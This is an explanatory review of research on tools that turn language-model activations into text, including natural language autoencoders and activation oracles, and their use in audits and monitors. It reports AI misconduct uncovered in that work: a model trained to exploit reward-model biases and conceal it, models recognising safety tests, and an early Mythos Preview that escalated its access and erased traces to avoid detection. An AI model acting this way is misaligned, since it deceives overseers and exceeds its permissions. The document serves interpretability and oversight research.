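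LatentQA instead trains the second model to answer questions about activations, using conversations for which researchers already know the answers. In one, the user asked for a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics, and the second model had to learn to answer, from the activations, that the assistant engages the user with such paradoxes. The fine-tuning method, latent interpretation tuning (LIT), feeds in the activations from every position at one layer, while Patchscopes uses a single position.

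Activation Oracles add other training tasks, such as inversion, in which the oracle reproduces up to 50 tokens of the text just before the activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained some oracles on two to three million inversion examples before teaching them to answer questions. In one test, these oracles tried to write out the preceding text instead of answering the question. The researchers also found that rewording a question could shift an oracle's score by about 10 per cent, and that a question can lead an oracle to make up an answer that fits the question.

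### The natural language autoencoder

Training on questions requires researchers to know what some activations contain. The natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in May 2026, avoids this by checking descriptions against the activation itself. It consists of two models. A verbalizer turns an activation h into a text z, called an explanation, and a reconstructor turns z back into a vector ĥ without access to h. Training minimises the average of

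‖h − ĥ‖²

with all activations scaled to length 1. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE). Like the R² scores for image patches, it is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than the average activation. If always guessing the average gave an error of 0.6 and the reconstructor got this down to 0.2, the FVE would be 0.67.

Both models start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives h in place of one token's starting vector. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced h, and a learned linear map turns its last-token state into ĥ. Without preparation, the copies write nonsense, so the researchers first trained them on another Claude model's summaries of the text before each activation. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

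In the main phase, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and reinforcement learning makes the ones that lead to the best reconstructions more likely. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's style close to the summaries. By the end, FVE was between 0.6 and 0.8. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French lowered FVE only slightly, so the two models had not developed much of a secret code.

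This objective doesn't favour information about the model over information about the input. If the verbalizer could write out the whole input, the reconstructor could process it as the original model had and arrive at nearly the same activation. The explanations can't copy the whole input, because they have fewer than 500 tokens and the training texts were longer, but they sometimes quote whole sentences. The verbalizer also began its training by learning to summarise the input.

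### A reader without activations

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* tests whether verbalizers provide anything beyond the input. It calls information privileged if one can get it from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. The researchers repeated tests that earlier work had used to support Patchscopes and LatentQA. In one, the input mentions a country and the verbalizer has to name its currency. Others ask for the country a dish comes from, an athlete's position or sport, the company behind a product, and the constellation of a star. As a baseline, they gave the same model the input text and the question, without any activations. The table shows the average fraction of correct answers.

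| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Patchscopes did worst even though it had the most attempts at each question. The researchers inserted each activation at every layer of the second model in turn and counted Patchscopes as correct if any of the outputs contained the right answer. With Llama, LIT did better than the text-only baseline on the two questions about athletes and worse on the one about dishes.

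The researchers then trained a copy of Llama to rebuild the input from the activations at every position of layer 15, and gave the rebuilt text to an ordinary Llama model. This method's average score was also 0.64. It did at least as well as LIT on four of the six tasks, and 8 percentage points worse on the two about athletes. Rebuilding the input from a single position lowered the average to about 0.3. Patchscopes scored about 0.1 when it was also limited to one source layer and one place to insert the activation.

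LIT could get "yen" from the activations for "Japan" in two ways. By layer 15, the activations may well contain "yen", and LIT may read it there. But the verbalizer is a copy of the target, so LIT may instead rebuild the input and supply the currency from the verbalizer's own weights. The test can't distinguish these explanations, and audits of unlearning have the same problem when the decoder's weights already contain the answers.

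To separate the target model's knowledge from the verbalizer's, the researchers invented people with a country, a favourite food, a favourite sport and three other attributes, and taught these facts only to the target. In one version of the data, the attributes fit the stereotypes that a person's name suggests, and LIT named the right country 72 per cent of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, LIT's accuracy fell to 3 per cent, and the verbalizers' answers matched the original, stereotyped attributes better than the shuffled ones the target had learned. In a third version, the names and attributes were entirely invented, and both LIT and Patchscopes scored zero on every question.

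In a further test, the verbalizer learned the invented facts too. The table gives averages over the six attributes.

| Who had learned the facts | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|
| Target and verbalizer | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Verbalizer only | 0.37 | 0.27 |

The verbalizers did no worse when the target had no information about these people, so they must have been reporting their own knowledge as the target's. It is less clear whether they missed much information in the activations. A linear probe averaged only 0.25 on the informed target's activations, with at most ten possible answers per attribute. Mentioning a person may not make the activations at the tested layers encode that person's favourite food. All the models in these experiments had about eight billion parameters, and the main tests were short factual questions.

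### A motive that the prompt doesn't mention

The best evidence that NLAs provide more than the input comes from an auditing game. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. Those researchers first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the models that grade answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. The auditor, an AI agent, wins if it discovers that the model knows it is exploiting biases in reward models, not just that the model has odd habits.

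Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that auditors with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) won 12 to 15 per cent of auditing games without access to the model's training data. Without an NLA, they won less than 3 per cent, even with other tools for studying activations. Winning auditors typically asked the model for something like a recipe, noticed chocolate in it, and found NLA explanations that mentioned known biases of reward models.

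These wins must come from more than restating the input. A request for an omelette recipe contains nothing about reward models, and auditors without the NLA could have the same conversations. The answer depends on the model's weights, which someone reading the text can't see.

The verbalizer's own knowledge is harder to rule out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the NLA only on general text, but both of its parts started as copies of the model with the hidden motive, so the verbalizer had in effect been trained on the documents too. This matters less to an auditor than it did with the invented people, because any knowledge the verbalizer started with came from the target's weights. But the explanations might not show that the target was using this knowledge when it wrote the recipe. It helps that mentions of reward-model bias were most frequent at the token that opens the assistant's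 turn, where earlier work had found a related signal. They were also absent from an NLA trained on a later layer. A direct test would give the same verbalizer activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5, which never learned about the study, and check whether the mentions disappear.

The advantage was also limited to one kind of audit. NLAs hardly helped auditors find more of the odd habits, and auditors who could search the pretraining documents did well without an NLA. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from activations, which they thought earlier rules had undervalued.

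### Signs of a suspected test

Safety tests are less informative if the model recognises them and behaves better as a result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to check whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. They had the NLA explain activations from 50 random positions in each response, and flagged the transcript if at least one explanation referred to a test or benchmark. They flagged 26 per cent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and less than 1 per cent of real conversations. Grading errors alone can't explain the difference. With 50 explanations per transcript, a grader that wrongly flagged one explanation in 500 would flag about 10 per cent of real conversations, far more than the study found.

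But the comparison does not rule out restatement. SWE-bench problems have a recognisable format, and some explanations name the benchmark, as a person might after reading the problem. The researchers also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. The rate fell or stayed the same in every case, but the rewriting also changed the text, so this test does not rule out restatement either.

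Steering is a better control because it leaves the prompt unchanged. The researchers computed the difference between activations for a prompt that announced a test and for a similar prompt that didn't. On all six evaluations they tried, the rate rose when they added this difference to the model's activations and fell when they subtracted it. Steering can also change the model's response, which the verbalizer's activations encode, but the effect appeared even on two question-answering benchmarks where the model never wrote that it was being tested.

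It is still unclear what in the activations produces these explanations. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that all these results would look the same if the activations encoded only that a prompt seems artificial or is formatted like a benchmark. On this view, the NLA detects a real difference between tests and ordinary use, but the evidence isn't enough to support the explanation that the model believes it is being tested.

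Other cases are more convincing because the researchers confirmed them in a different way. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka", the first plausible hint in the prompt. Across five transcripts, each of which switched to a different language, the explanations often mentioned the language of the coming answer and almost never mentioned other languages. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. They would have had little reason to look for such data from the prompt alone.

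The researchers also tested some explanations by editing them. In one experiment, the system prompt promised a reward for even numbers, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number when the user asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation at one token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. The explanation revealed nothing new, since the reward was in the prompt, but the experiment connects the explanation to something that affects the model's choice. Šekrst and Geld point out that the added vector may work like a changed instruction, in which case the result would not show that the model had held a belief about its reward.

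### What explanations add to the transcript

An auditor usually has the transcript already, so the value of an explanation depends on how much it adds to the transcript. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) measured this with thousands of naturally occurring oddities in models' answers. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 attempts, evidently because the function's parameters were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

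Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then had to predict from a transcript whether a proposed change to the prompt would alter the behaviour. A change counted as effective if it shifted the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if the shift was at most 15. Opus could also consult an Activation Oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation down into a short list of learned features. None of the three improved its predictions over the transcript alone. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors, and after another model had spent a night optimising how Opus used the tools.

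The tools did change individual predictions, improving some and worsening others. NLA explanations usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that the first caused the second for only 0.6 per cent of the effective changes. The result is consistent with the auditing game. In that game, researchers had trained in a motive that no transcript revealed, but a capable reader can often guess the cause of a natural mistake from the transcript. A single activation may also contain little about how the model would have answered a different prompt.

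Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a case where explanations of activations were more useful than the text, at least to a weaker model. They asked Qwen3 8B to estimate a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, or the native language of someone writing in English. They gave it either the text or explanations of four to eight of its own activations on that text. Qwen was more accurate with the explanations for almost all of the 32 ways of asking.

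Qwen was more accurate with the verbalizer's output than with the text alone, so the verbalizer was probably not just repeating the text. The much stronger Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone, so the information was already in the input. The verbalizer therefore increased the usable information for Qwen without adding any mutual information. Such a tool helps most when the reader is weaker than the model it monitors, as people who oversee very capable models expect to be.

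### Invented details

NLA explanations often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that does not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred at neighbouring tokens. They therefore look for repeated themes when they read explanations.

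*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. A language model split each explanation into claims and compared them with the source text. Between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. Yet a reader with only the explanation could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time.

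One source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the explanation contained three wrong names: Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. Two of the surnames share several letters with the real one, so the activation presumably contained part of its spelling. The percentages also make NLAs look worse than they are in one respect, because a correct statement about what the model was planning to write would count as unsupported if it wasn't in the source text.

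Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. But when Lek and colleagues later trained new NLAs on three open models, unsupported claims and writing errors increased as reconstruction improved. The explanations also became more informative, so a better reconstruction score is not evidence that individual claims are more reliable.

### Recognising an activation and describing it

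*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, October 2026) tested whether the reconstructor can distinguish true explanations from false ones. The experiment used Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5 7B and activations from 40 real conversations. The reconstructor turned each explanation into a vector, and Denamganaï checked which of the 40 activations was closest to it. The closest activation was the right one 95.0 per cent of the time, compared with 2.5 per cent for guessing.

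Another model then changed one claim in each explanation, for instance from trademark law to copyright, and left almost every other word unchanged. These falsified versions still picked out the right activation 94.9 per cent of the time. In direct comparisons, the original was closer to the activation than the falsified version in 60.2 per cent of cases. But there were only 35 conversations, and the 95 per cent confidence interval of 47 to 73 per cent includes chance, which is 50 per cent.

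The geometry explains why one false word matters so little. The reconstructed vector was already about 22 degrees away from the true activation. Changing one word moved it by another 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. By Pythagoras, which is accurate enough for small angles, the new error is

√(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 degrees

and the measured increase for a falsified claim was indeed 0.06 degrees. Using the explanation of a different conversation added almost 24 degrees. Lightly rewording an explanation without changing its meaning added 1.8, about 30 times as much as making one of its claims false. Training rewards the verbalizer for small reconstruction errors, so it has almost no reason to prefer the true word to a similar false one.

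The 60.2 per cent figure may understate how well the reconstructor responds to truth. Denamganaï assumed that the original explanations were true, but Lek and colleagues judged 93 per cent of the claims from Anthropic's NLA for the same model to be unsupported or contradicted. Many comparisons may therefore have been between two false claims, which can't show whether the reconstructor responds to truth. The finding that changing a claim hardly affects the reconstruction doesn't depend on this assumption.

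All the changed claims were about the content of the conversation, so anyone with the transcript could have checked them. Claims about a model's plans or intentions are harder to verify, and Denamganaï did not test them. Šekrst and Geld argue more generally that an explanation can contain enough information to identify an activation while giving a false account of what the activation does. Reconstruction rewards only the information that identifies the activation.

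### Training for fewer inventions

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reconstruction loss, which can fail to reward true and useful statements. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and the explanation correctly says "horizontal". Left and right are both still possible and cancel out, so the reconstructor's best guess has an average squared error of 2, the same as with no explanation.

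Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and has it remove the noise with the help of the explanation. If the noisy copy lies halfway between up and right, the word "horizontal" settles the matter and now earns a reward. Explanations remained about as useful as with the standard method, while the share of unsupported or contradicted claims fell:

| Model | Anthropic's released NLA | Standard method, retrained | Flow-NLA |
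|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus 8B | – | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Most claims are still unsupported, so an auditor would have to check them just as carefully.

Bazzani and Mossing tried a more direct remedy in November 2026. For the last 50 rounds of training, they used a language model to reward claims that the text confirmed and penalise those that the text refuted. This made verifiable claims considerably more accurate, but when they applied the reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and evasive.

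Such a reward could make explanations more accurate by making them more like summaries of the input. Lek and colleagues decided against training on the source text partly because it might make explanations cover less of what only the activations contain. One of Bazzani and Mossing's results fits this concern. With the extra reward, the NLA scored about the same or better on most of their tests, but it got worse at the test that depends least on the text, which was naming a concept they had added directly to the activations.

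They also found that longer training can make an NLA less useful for audits. All the scores they measured rose in the first 100 rounds. Explanations then became worse at revealing a book's period or the method behind a mathematical answer, even though reconstruction kept improving. Other details, including quotations from the input, may help the reconstructor more.

### Audits and production monitors

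Anthropic has used NLAs since the audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Bazzani and Mossing describe how an early version of Mythos Preview found a way to gain extra access rights on a computer and then removed the traces. The explanations described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. NLAs suit auditing because investigators can treat an explanation as a lead and look for independent evidence, as they did with the Russian answers.

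Continuous monitoring is more demanding because an NLA writes hundreds of tokens about every activation it reads, whereas a probe adds only a tiny amount of computation per token. At 300 tokens per explanation, explaining every position in a 10,000-token conversation would take three million tokens. In May, Anthropic therefore considered it impractical to run NLAs on whole transcripts or to use them to monitor training at scale.

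Averaging neighbouring activations before describing them would take less compute, but Bazzani and Mossing found that the best number to average depends on the signal. When a model had invented a result for a failed task, averaging over more of the invented passage made the descriptions more likely to reveal the invention. But a word that the model had learned to keep secret showed up mainly at one position, so averaging diluted it, just as averaging probe scores dilutes a single high one.

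*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards safety work aimed at results in 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading models' written reasoning may become less effective as a safeguard. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

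According to Lindsey, tools that translate activations into text are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Besides inventing details, they can miss what a model has openly written. In a test that gave Opus 4.6 an opportunity for blackmail, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA detected that suspicion. This was partly because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled only 50 positions from responses of several thousand tokens. But even explanations of activations right next to the written suspicion did not mention it.
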